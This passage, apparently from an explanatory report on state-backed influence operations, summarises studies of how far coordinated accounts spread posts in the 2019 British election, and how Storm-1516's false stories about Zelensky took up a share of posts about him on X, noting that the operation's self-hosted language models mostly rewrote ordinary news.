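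Some campaigns can succeed even when coordinated accounts have little influence on average. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how tweets spread during the 2019 British election. They then simulated how posts would spread from the accounts of known state-backed operations and from the same number of accounts at the center of each network. Posts from several of the operations spread at least as widely as those from the central accounts. The simulation used one fixed probability that a message would pass between any two connected users, so it measures how well placed the accounts were to spread posts, not whether anybody believed them.

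The clearest recent evidence of an effect is on what people talk about. Warren and Linvill tracked 11 false Storm-1516 stories about Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases, including a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all X posts about Zelensky in the week after it appeared. That share could include posts that mocked or denied the story, since they would contain the same keywords. But Warren and Linvill argue that Russia is mainly trying to change the conversation, and posts denying a story still keep people talking about it.

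Storm-1516 is therefore the best-documented user of self-hosted models and one of the few operations with a measured effect of this size. Its models may have contributed little to that effect, since they mostly rewrote ordinary news and the planted stories probably came from elsewhere.
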